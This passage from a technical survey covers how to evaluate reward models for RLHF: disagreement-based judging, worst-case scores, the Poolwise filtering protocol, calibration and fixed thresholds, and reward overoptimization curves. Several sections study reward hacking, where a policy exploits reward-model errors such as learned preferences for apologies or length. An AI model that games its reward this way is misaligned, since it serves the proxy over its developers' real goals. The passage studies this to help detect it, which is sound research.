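Ten reward models form 45 pairings, so this took 450 judgments instead of the 10,000 needed to judge every answer pair. The ranking was stable when the team repeated the procedure with new prompts and answers, while rankings from the same number of randomly chosen pairs varied much more. Claude's judgments also matched the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of 200 selected pairs.

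The resulting ranking differs considerably from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led Malik and colleagues' table, came last. It agreed with Claude on only 24.9% of its selected pairs, compared with 91.6% for the winner, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B.

When two reward models prefer different answers, exactly one of them can agree with the judge, so these percentages have to average close to 50% across all ten models (the actual average is 49.9%). A score of 24.9% therefore means that the judge usually agreed with the other models tested in these extreme cases, not that the model ranks three quarters of ordinary pairs wrongly.

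The rescaling may also favor some reward models, because a single extreme score compresses a model's other scores into a narrow range. If A's gaps reach 0.8 and B's rarely exceed 0.1, the largest discrepancies will mostly be pairs on which A's preference is among its clearest and B's is among its weakest. Dividing each model's score gaps by their standard deviation would reduce this problem.

The method cannot detect errors that all the candidates share. If they all overrate long answers to the same extent, those answers cause no disagreement and are never sent to the judge.

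Luo and colleagues trained no policies, and other experiments give mixed evidence on whether their disagreement ranking predicts training results. The low position of the leading Skywork model fits its poor training results in the experiments of Shang and colleagues. The first place of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B fits less well with the results of Frick, Li and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to choose training pairs for DPO and let users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, vote on the resulting policies. The policy trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 1173, about the same as the untrained policy at 1178. ArmoRM, which came fifth in the disagreement ranking, produced a policy that scored 1189.

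The method is most useful for a short final list. Three candidates form three pairings, so 50 answer pairs per pairing require 150 judgments. The number of pairings grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates, so 20 candidates would require 9,500 judgments at the same rate. The prompts and answers should come from the planned training run, and the judge should be allowed to declare a tie. A candidate fails if it repeatedly loses for the same reason. A candidate's losses deserve more attention than the final ranking because they show which errors its rivals avoid.

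### Worst-case scores and averages

A reward model with a good average score may still be poor in one area, and a policy could learn to exploit that weakness. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, therefore recommends leaderboards designed to expose shortcomings instead of averaging results. He cites Frick and colleagues, who found that pessimistic scores are better indicators of training results.

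They tested this on their nine DPO policies, which, together with a few untrained models, had received 12,190 votes. They took each reward model's accuracy in six prompt categories, including coding, mathematics and instruction following, and rescaled each category to have the same mean and spread across reward models. Without this step, the hardest category would nearly always have the lowest score. They then replaced the average of the six scores with different quantiles, from the minimum to the maximum.

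Comparing reward models by their minimum score across categories instead of their average can reverse their ranking. Suppose one model scores 0.5 in five categories and −1.5 in the sixth, while another scores 0 in all six. The first has the higher average (0.17 versus 0), but the second has the higher minimum (0 versus −1.5).

Frick and colleagues found that lower quantiles correlated better with the users' votes for nearly every measure they tried. The correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80 near the low end, compared with 0.77 for the benchmark's headline result. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.29 to 0.96, so the experiment cannot establish that the low quantile is better. Frick and colleagues say only that lower scores "may correlate more" with results, a caution that Gehrmann's summary omits.

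Their explanation is that the policy can exploit weakness in any domain. The experiment hardly tested this, because DPO trained the policy on a fixed set of answers sampled beforehand, so it could not search for new ways to raise its score. Worst-case scores might matter more in policy gradient training, but none of these studies compared them with average scores in that setting.

A minimum is also noisier than an average. If a reward model is equally good in six domains and each score has a standard error of 2 points, its lowest score will on average be 2.5 points too low. The developer should therefore retest the weakest domain on new pairs before rejecting a candidate. The developer should count only domains that appear in the policy's training prompts, since a weakness in code does little harm to a policy trained entirely on customer service questions. If the weakness is real, the developer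 can choose another reward model or use a separate grader for that domain.

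## Comparing scores between prompts

Ranking tests compare answers to the same prompt, which is also the only comparison best-of-N requires. A developer who filters a dataset also has to compare answers to different prompts. Keeping the top 30% may mean choosing between a summary that scores 2.1 and a program that scores 1.8, and a reward model can rank the answers to each prompt perfectly without scoring summaries and programs on a common scale.

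### When a prompt's overall level matters

The table shows which uses of the scores are affected when every score for one prompt rises by the same amount. Most of the cases come from *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026).

| Use of the scores | Effect of raising all scores for one prompt |
|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | None |
| Best-of-N | None |
| Policy gradient with a baseline for each prompt | None |
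| Comparing two policies on the same prompts | None |
| Keeping the top share of a dataset | Different answers may stay |
| Accepting every answer above one threshold | Different answers may pass |

Bradley–Terry training leaves each prompt's overall level undetermined, and a small example shows what can go wrong:

| Prompt | Answer | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | B | 3 | 0.5 |
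| 2 | C | 2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | D | 1 | 2.5 |

The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, so its within-prompt accuracy is 100%. But a developer who keeps the higher-scoring half of the responses gets C and D, which have a mean quality of 1.5. Random selection would average 2.5, and the best choice, A and B, averages 3.5. Subtracting 3 from both scores for prompt 2 would correct the selection without changing either ranking.

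Conversely, a high correlation across a whole dataset does not show that a judge is suitable for best-of-N. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used GPT-5 to rate four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 within prompts, and best-of-4 selection achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Most of the variance was between prompts (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference scores), so agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47.

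### The Poolwise protocol

Poolwise tests the filtering decision directly:

1. Collect a pool of $N$ answers to many prompts. Each answer needs a quality label $u_i$ from outside the reward model, such as a human rating or the result of an automatic check.
2. Score all the answers and keep the $K$ highest, where $K$ is a chosen share of $N$. The main experiments keep 30%. A fixed rule that ignores the labels breaks ties.
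3. Calculate selected quality, the mean label of the set $S$ of kept answers:

$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in S} u_i.$$

4. Compare $U$ with the mean of the whole pool, which random selection would achieve on average, and with $U_{\text{best}}$, the mean of the $K$ answers with the highest labels.
5. Report within-prompt accuracy separately.

The protocol also splits the shortfall from $U_{\text{best}}$ into two parts. Imagine that someone who knows the labels decides how many answers to keep for each prompt, but must take them in the reward model's order. Let $U_{\text{order}}$ be the highest mean quality that this person can reach. Then

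$$U_{\text{best}} - U = \underbrace{(U_{\text{order}} - U)}_{\text{allocation}} + \underbrace{(U_{\text{best}} - U_{\text{order}})}_{\text{ordering}}.$$

In the example above, keeping both answers to prompt 1 and neither answer to prompt 2 gives 3.5, so the whole shortfall of 2 is due to allocation. Ordering mistakes add to the shortfall only if one of the misordered answers is kept and the other is dropped. If the reward model also scored B above A, the ordering shortfall would still be zero with two places to fill, because both answers would be kept, but it would be 1 with only one place.

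### Training on each prompt's average rating

A reward model can learn a prompt's level if its training data contain ratings instead of only preferences. Let $e_j$ be the difference between an answer's score and its rating, and $\bar e$ the mean of these differences over the $n$ answers to a prompt. The usual squared-error loss then splits into two terms:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + \bar e^{\,2}.$$

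The sum on the right measures errors in the gaps between answers to the same prompt. The last term, $\bar e^{\,2}$, measures how far the prompt's mean score is from its mean rating.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the same reward model. One used the full loss, another used mean ratings shuffled among prompts, and the third left out the term for the mean. The training data came from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and included 5,239 prompts with four answers each. The team trained each version five times at two sizes, then tested it on 1,123 other prompts:

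| Size and version | Within-prompt accuracy | Selected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, correct means | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| 1.7B, shuffled means | 74.7% | 3.23 |
| 1.7B, no means | 76.1% | 3.23 |
| 0.6B, correct means | 73.4% | 3.30 |
| 0.6B, shuffled means | 73.7% | 3.18 |
| 0.6B, no means | 74.2% | 3.20 |

Random selection gave a helpfulness score of 2.85, and selection by the labels gave 3.81. At both sizes, the version without means ranked answers best but selected a worse set than the version with correct means. At 1.7B, using correct means raised the helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.12 points (95% interval 0.07 to 0.16), from 39% to 52% of the possible improvement over random selection. The version without means led in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the experiment mainly shows that reward models with similar accuracy can differ clearly in how well they filter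 answers.

When the team trained on answer pairs from the newer HelpSteer2 dataset, the reversal did not appear, and the version with correct means was best on both measures. In the same runs, at 1.7B, training on correct means and ordinary Bradley–Terry training gave almost equal best-of-4 results (a difference of 0.02 points, with an interval that includes zero). But training on correct means improved selection across prompts by 0.18 points, and nearly all of that advantage would not have shown up in a best-of-4 test.

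Developers who have only preference data could also ask annotators to compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not require both answers to belong to the same prompt. It also shows that, under its assumptions, the answers in these pairs differ more in quality on average, which improves the annotations. In practice, annotators would need a common standard for judging, for example, whether a poem is better than a program.

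### Subtracting each prompt's average score

Another possible remedy, which needs no new training, is to sample several reference answers to each prompt, score them, and subtract their mean score from the candidate answers' scores. This keeps the rankings within each prompt and removes differences in score level between prompts. In the example above, subtracting each pair's mean would leave A and C tied for first and raise the selected quality from 1.5 to 3.

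Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that it usually made selection worse on real data. They tested six public reward models on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated answers each, and kept 454 of the 1,512 answers. Two small language models each wrote six reference answers per prompt. Random selection gives 2.83 on this pool, and selection by the labels gives 3.73.

| Reward model | Trained on | Selected helpfulness | Change after subtraction | Allocation shortfall before | Ordering shortfall |
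|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | 0.425 | 0.035 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | 0.449 | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | 0.476 | 0.055 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 0.363 | 0.040 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 0.416 | 0.037 |
| DPA (Mistral-7B) | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 0.386 | 0.035 |

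Subtraction replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected answers, mostly with less helpful ones. Some HelpSteer prompts have better answers than others, and the original scores partly reflected this. Across prompts, the reward models' mean scores correlated with the mean human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. These mean scores were informative even for the three models trained on pairs, which lost about as much from the subtraction as the others, or more.

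The allocation shortfall is about ten times as large as the ordering shortfall, but part of it is unavoidable. Only one annotator rated each answer, and the ideal allocation benefits from every rating that happened to be generous, which no reward model could predict.

The team repeated the test with two other kinds of quality label. On IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer follows instructions, subtraction lowered the pass rate of selected answers by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On RoSE, a set of news summaries labeled by how much of the key content they include, five of the six models did worse, four of them by a statistically clear margin. The sixth, ArmoRM, barely changed (+0.003 on a 0-to-1 scale, with an interval that includes zero).

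The loss also depends on which model generates the reference answers. With six answers from a third small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the HelpSteer losses ranged from 0.02 to 0.26 points. These results are a good reason not to subtract prompt means by default when the goal is to keep the most helpful answers.

Selecting the highest-scoring answers across all prompts may not suit every dataset, because it favors prompts that are easy to answer well and can drop difficult ones entirely. Keeping the best answer to every prompt avoids this but somewhat lowers average quality. On one half of the HelpSteer prompts, ArmoRM's top answer to each prompt had a mean helpfulness of 3.24, compared with 3.40 for the top 30% of the pool.

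### Choosing a reward model by selected quality

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether selected quality is a better basis for choosing a reward model than within-prompt accuracy. They chose among nine candidates using half of the HelpSteer prompts, measured selected helpfulness on the other half, then swapped the halves. Choosing by selected quality gained an average of 0.04 points over choosing by accuracy, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.08.

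This advantage is small and depends on a single decision. In one direction, both rules picked ArmoRM. In the other, the accuracy rule picked DPA, while the selected-quality rule picked ArmoRM, which did 0.08 points better. The advantage disappeared when the team removed the 57 prompts whose four answers all had the same rating. Those prompts cannot affect within-prompt accuracy, but they matter for filtering because a filter should keep all four answers if they are excellent and remove all four if they are poor.

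Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) also tested comparability in *WildReward*. They trained a reward model on how satisfied users seemed in their next message to a chatbot. They took 948 answers from different conversations and measured how often an answer with positive feedback scored above one with negative feedback. WildReward did clearly better than reward models trained on preference pairs. But the test labels were extracted from the same kind of feedback as the training labels, in much the same way. In the HelpSteer test, WildReward's selection had a mean helpfulness of 3.24, within the range of the six models in the table, so its advantage did not carry over to human ratings.

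It is also unclear whether better selection leads to better language models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained policies on data filtered with the original scores and with the centered ones, and found no difference. Each policy won only 50 to 51% of comparisons against the untrained one, so the experiment had little chance of showing which filter was better. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a model trained to evaluate text, reports that filtering with reward models worked much better than random selection on some datasets but made less difference on others. The evidence for Poolwise comes from one recent preprint and is based on the quality of the selected data, not on the models trained with it.

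### Calibration and fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold works only if a reward model's scores are sensibly ordered across prompts and calibrated, meaning that they agree with absolute quality. For example, if the scores translate into probabilities that an answer is acceptable, about 80% of the answers with a probability of 80% should be acceptable.

Gehrmann points out that benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 do not measure calibration and may therefore miss faults that affect training. He recommends including it in future benchmarks. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), researchers measure the calibration of rewards only on fixed test sets, if at all.

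Some published calibration figures depend only on how scores differ within a prompt. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) converts the scores of the four answers to each RewardBench 2 prompt into probabilities that each answer is the best, and reports that well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate. Peng and colleagues converted the gap between two scores into a probability that the reward model had ranked the pair correctly. The average error was 2.8 percentage points for WildReward and 8.8 for ArmoRM. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt would change none of these figures, so they cannot show whether one threshold suits all prompts.

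For a threshold, the developer needs answers that people have judged acceptable or unacceptable. A common method, Platt scaling, uses them to fit two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\,r + b)}},$$

where $r$ is the score and $p$ the estimated probability that the answer is acceptable. If $a$ is positive, this formula never changes the order of the scores, so it cannot improve the selection of a fixed share of answers. It only helps the developer decide where to put the threshold.

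*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes three obstacles. Absolute judgments are expensive and more subjective than preferences, the right conversion from scores to probabilities depends on the prompt, and the conversion becomes outdated as training changes the policy's answers. Suppose that answers with a score of 2 are acceptable 90% of the time for coding questions and 50% of the time for creative writing. If both kinds are equally common, a single conversion gives 70%, which is correct on average but too low for coding and too high for creative writing. Fitting a separate conversion for each kind would solve this, but it requires enough labels for both.

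Scores can also be hard to compare when the answers come from different language models. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examined reward models that estimate a language model's chance of reaching the right result from a partly finished solution. They consistently overestimated this chance, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. A threshold set on a strong model's answers could therefore let through too many bad answers from a weak one.

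Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how well score thresholds transfer between sets of prompts. Thresholds that accepted 30% of answers on one half of the HelpSteer prompts accepted 26 to 35% on the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same thresholds accepted 46 to 60% for five of the six models. The share of accepted answers rated below 2 also rose, from at most 3% to between 3 and 9%, so the higher acceptance rates do not seem to reflect better answers. The two datasets used different annotators and rating procedures, which may explain part of the change.

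Good calibration alone does not make a reward model useful. If 70% of all answers are acceptable, a model that gives every answer a probability of 70% is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate answers. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for acceptable, 0 for unacceptable), so lower is better. The model that always predicts 70% scores 0.21, while a model that correctly gives half the answers 90% and the other half 50% scores 0.17.

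### Testing a reward model as a filter

The test pool should come from the dataset the developer plans to filter, with its usual mix of prompts and several answers to each. Annotators should rate all answers on the same written scale and see different kinds of prompts in mixed order, so that a 3 for a summary means the same as a 3 for a program. At least two people should rate each answer, because errors in single ratings make the allocation shortfall look larger than it is.

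The developer can then apply every candidate reward model at the planned retention rate and compare the quality of the selected answers, including the result of keeping the best answer to each prompt. A breakdown by type of prompt shows whether a candidate discards one type almost entirely. With 378 prompts, the 95% intervals in the subtraction experiment were roughly ±0.05 to 0.1 points, while the six models' original results differed by only 0.13 points. A few hundred prompts can therefore identify a poor filter but will rarely show which of several good filters is better.

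A developer who plans to use a fixed threshold should test it on a second batch of labeled answers, measuring what share passes and how many of the passing answers are unacceptable. The developer should measure both separately for each type of prompt and each language model that wrote the answers, and repeat the check whenever the prompts or language models change.

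## Tracking true quality as optimization increases

When a developer uses a reward model to filter existing answers, a sample of those answers is a fair test. Training changes what the policy writes, so high-scoring answers become common even if they were too rare to appear in any test. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose the starting policy apologizes needlessly in one answer out of 2,000. A test with 500 pairs of its answers would contain no needless apologies 61% of the time, and one or two would barely change the accuracy. A policy trained on the scores could still end up apologizing in every answer.

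To find such problems, a developer has to increase optimization in steps and measure the ground-truth reward at each one.

### The curve that Gao and colleagues found

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth to avoid the cost of human labels. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy with best-of-N and with PPO.

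The gold reward first rose and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $R$ is the gain in gold reward, these formulas fit the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In the best-of-N formula, $\alpha$ is the initial slope and $\beta$ determines how soon the curve turns down. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or N of about 150. The whole gain disappears at 16 nats, which would take an N of about 24 million. Best-of-N can therefore pass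 its peak without much visible loss of true quality at any practical N.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000. The PPO formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies and more preference data led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence, so it acted much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

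The curves are averages over many prompts, and results on a single prompt can be erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one proxy scored "A sponge" highest at N = 10, an answer about tornadoes at N = 100, and one about potholes at N = 30,000. The gold reward model also wrongly scored the pothole answer (0.55) above the sponge (0.48). Because the gold model stands in for the ground truth, the curves measure agreement with its scores, including its errors.

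### What later work changed

The pattern also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to methods that learn directly from preferences, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward. Correcting for answer length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the ground-truth rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

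$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ applies even to a perfect reward model. At 1.84 nats, the usual figure for best-of-16, the limit is $1.92\sigma$, slightly above the $1.77\sigma$ gained by perfect selection from 16 answers. The part with $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers. When this part is the smaller of the two, raising the limit on useful optimization by one nat takes about 2.7 times as much data.

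In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gain over all tested values of N grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted far better than $\sqrt{M}$ ($R^2$ of 0.992 against 0.803), but hardly better than $\log M$ (0.990). With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better. The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The gains may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons.

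The theory predicts that gains level off rather than fall. It assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the data, whereas a real reward model can be badly wrong about unfamiliar answers.

### How selection favors errors

Even a reward model whose errors are pure chance will disappoint under selection. Take five answers, with errors that average zero and are unrelated to quality:

| Answer | True quality | Error | Score |
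|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| B | 7 | +2 | 9 |
| C | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| E | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The average quality and the average score are both 6. Choosing the answer with the top score gives B, which scores 3 points above average but is only 1 point above average in quality. The other 2 points are error. An answer is more likely to get the top score if its error is positive, so choosing by score favors positive errors as well as quality. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

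If true quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, with $Z$ averaging zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \left(s - \mathbb{E}[X]\right)\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If true quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality. Such a reward model has a ranking accuracy of 75%. True quality still rises with the score, no matter how strongly the developer selects for high scores, so regressional Goodhart alone cannot explain why the gold reward fell.

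Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of the training data but much worse beyond it. Wen and colleagues also suspect that effects other than regressional Goodhart occurred in their experiments.

A small addition to the normal case produces a falling curve. Suppose that one answer in 500 has a defect that makes its true quality −3, three standard deviations below average, but that the reward model scores it above all others:

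| N | KL formula | Apparent gain, chance errors only | True gain, chance errors only | True gain, with the defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −2.29 |

The defect lowers ranking accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points. It does little harm at N = 16, but at N = 1,000 the selected answers are far worse than random ones.

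### Drawing the curve with best-of-N

Best-of-N lets a developer draw such a curve without training anything:

1. Take about 200 prompts from the intended application and sample about 1,000 answers to each from the starting policy.
2. Score every answer with each candidate reward model and with the trusted stand-in for the ground truth.
3. For N = 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,000, calculate the average proxy reward and ground-truth reward of the answers that each candidate would select.
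4. Plot both against N on a logarithmic axis, and resample the prompts to estimate the uncertainty.

One pool of answers is enough for all values of N. Sort a prompt's $S$ answers from the lowest score to the highest. If there are no ties, the answer in position $i$ is the best of N randomly drawn answers with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{N-1} \Big/ \binom{S}{N}.$$

With four answers and N = 2, these probabilities are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Averaging the rewards with these weights gives a much steadier estimate than drawing N answers once. The advantage disappears as N approaches $S$, where the result depends on a single answer per prompt.

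If people provide the ground truth, grading the whole pool is too expensive. The developer can instead have them grade only the answer that the reward model picks from the first N answers to each prompt. With six values of N and 200 prompts, this requires at most 1,200 grades per candidate reward model, and fewer when the same answer wins at several values of N.

The tested range should extend well beyond the N planned for use. In the table above, the values for N = 16 and N = 64 are so close that no test of practical size could show which is higher, but the value at N = 1,000 is clearly much lower. Average reward is also a better vertical axis than win rate. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-N can beat the starting policy in at most N/(N + 1) of comparisons. That limit is 94% at N = 16 and 98% at N = 64,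 so a good reward model soon has little room to improve its win rate.

#### Converting N into KL divergence

To compare a best-of-N curve with published ones, researchers usually convert N with the formula

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

We can derive the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the policy by ranking answers by their quantile $u$, the share of the policy's answers that score lower. For a random answer, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N, it has density $N u^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-N answers, $\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/N$, this equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$.

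The result is 1.84 nats at N = 16 and 3.17 at N = 64. The derivation assumes that the same answer practically never appears twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound. If a policy has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the probability of every answer is small compared with $1/N^2$. Long answers usually meet this condition, but one-word answers often don't. Comparing candidate reward models on the same pool at the same N avoids the conversion.

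### Where policy gradient departs from best-of-N

Policy gradient training can reach answers that no practical best-of-N test will find. Best-of-N makes an answer at most N times as common, so at N = 1,000 a defect that occurs once in a million answers would appear in at most one in a thousand selected answers. Policy gradient training has no such limit because each step builds on the previous one. Small increases in an answer's probability can therefore compound, though low reward variance can slow this process.

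Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N both to reach peak true quality and to go past it. Changes that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward, such as using different synonyms, can still increase a policy's KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence is therefore a reasonable scale for comparing reward models under one optimization method, but not for comparing methods.

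Best-of-N and PPO looked more alike when the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward. PPO initially required a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher. A developer can therefore note the proxy reward at which best-of-N's gold reward starts to fall, and grade a sample of the PPO policy's answers when its proxy reward on the same prompts reaches that level. Because PPO's gold reward peaked higher, reaching that level does not by itself justify stopping the run.

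If the curve falls at moderate N, that is a good reason to reject the reward model for both best-of-N and policy gradient training. A steady rise supports using it for best-of-N within the tested range, but is much weaker evidence that it will work for a long policy gradient run.

### Benchmarks that track overoptimization

Drawing these curves takes many samples, so Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for benchmark designs that would predict the curves. They tested 14 public reward models on 500 mathematics problems with up to 1,024 answers each, so each model had to score over 500,000 answers.

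They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula to the results and defined the degree of overoptimization as

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $f$ is the fitted curve for the ground truth, $g$ is the one for the proxy, and $k$ marks the end of the tested range. If the area between the curves is 0.6 and the area under $f$ is 2, then $\gamma$ is 0.3. A lower value is better. As the ground truth, the team used either the strongest reward model in its best-of-64 test or the correctness of the final answer. Because $\gamma$ summarizes the whole range in one number, it cannot distinguish a steady small shortfall from a sudden collapse at high N.

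Reward models with a low $\gamma$ gave better results in both best-of-64 and PPO, and the relationship had an $r^2$ above 0.7 for PPO. Part of the best-of-N relationship is built in, because $\gamma$ and the result on these 500 problems both depend on whether the selected answers are correct. The PPO results and a second set of problems, from the Chinese college entrance exam, are more independent evidence.

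Kim and colleagues then compared 16 benchmark designs. "All" in the table means that every correct answer must score above every incorrect one, and "pairs" is the average over all pairings. The last two columns show how closely results on each design tracked $\gamma$ for two policies, with correctness as the ground truth:

| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Scoring | $r^2$, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | $r^2$, Llama 3 8B Instruct |
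|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by a human | 1 by GPT-4 before RLHF | All | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 by GPT-4o | 1 by GPT-4 before RLHF | All | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 1 by GPT-4o | 1 by a random model | All | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1 by GPT-4o | 9 by random models | All | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | Pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 3 by random models | 3 by random models | Pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |
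| 3 by random models | 3 by random models | All | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The top row shows RewardBench's design for mathematics. Its human solutions average 219 tokens, compared with 407 for GPT-4o's step-by-step versions, and the incorrect answers also tend to be long, so a reward model could pass by preferring short answers. Designs worked better when correct and incorrect answers looked alike, when the answers came from many language models, and when each problem had several answers. Rewriting one answer in three styles added little. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also recommends closely matched answers and one-to-many comparisons.

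Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark only to match $\gamma$. One design had an $r^2$ near 0.9 for $\gamma$ but only 0.74 for PPO results, while another reached more than 0.83 for PPO. They see this as an instance of Goodhart's law and recommend using $\gamma$ to check benchmarks, not as the goal. The PPO experiments included only nine or ten reward models per policy, too few to separate 0.74 from 0.83. The warning is still reasonable, because $\gamma$ comes from best-of-N, and a benchmark that matched it perfectly would miss everything that best-of-N misses about policy gradient.

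The designs carried over only partly to other subjects. With nine reward models and best-of-16, the recommended design predicted results on code better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. On safety, the rank correlation exceeded 0.6, but $r^2$ was not significant.

### Why a low average error is not a guarantee

Better test data cannot remove the problem completely. Fluri and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study reward models that have a low error on the data distribution but lead to a policy with high regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable ground-truth reward. Wen and colleagues express it as a share of the possible range, counting only policies within a given KL divergence of the starting one:

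$$\text{regret} = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's average ground-truth reward, and the other two terms are the highest and lowest averages within reach.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low average error does guarantee low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. A case with three answers shows how both statements can be true:

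| Answer | Share of the data | Ground-truth reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 49.95% | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.05% | −1 | 2 |

The average absolute error is only 0.0015, but a policy that maximizes the score always gives the bad answer, so its regret is 100%. For the bad answer to outscore the good one, its score must be wrong by more than 2, which makes the average error at least 0.001. An average error below 0.001 would therefore rule out this failure. But this threshold is proportional to the probability of the bad answer, and a particular answer of several hundred tokens can be so improbable that no test could confirm an error that low.

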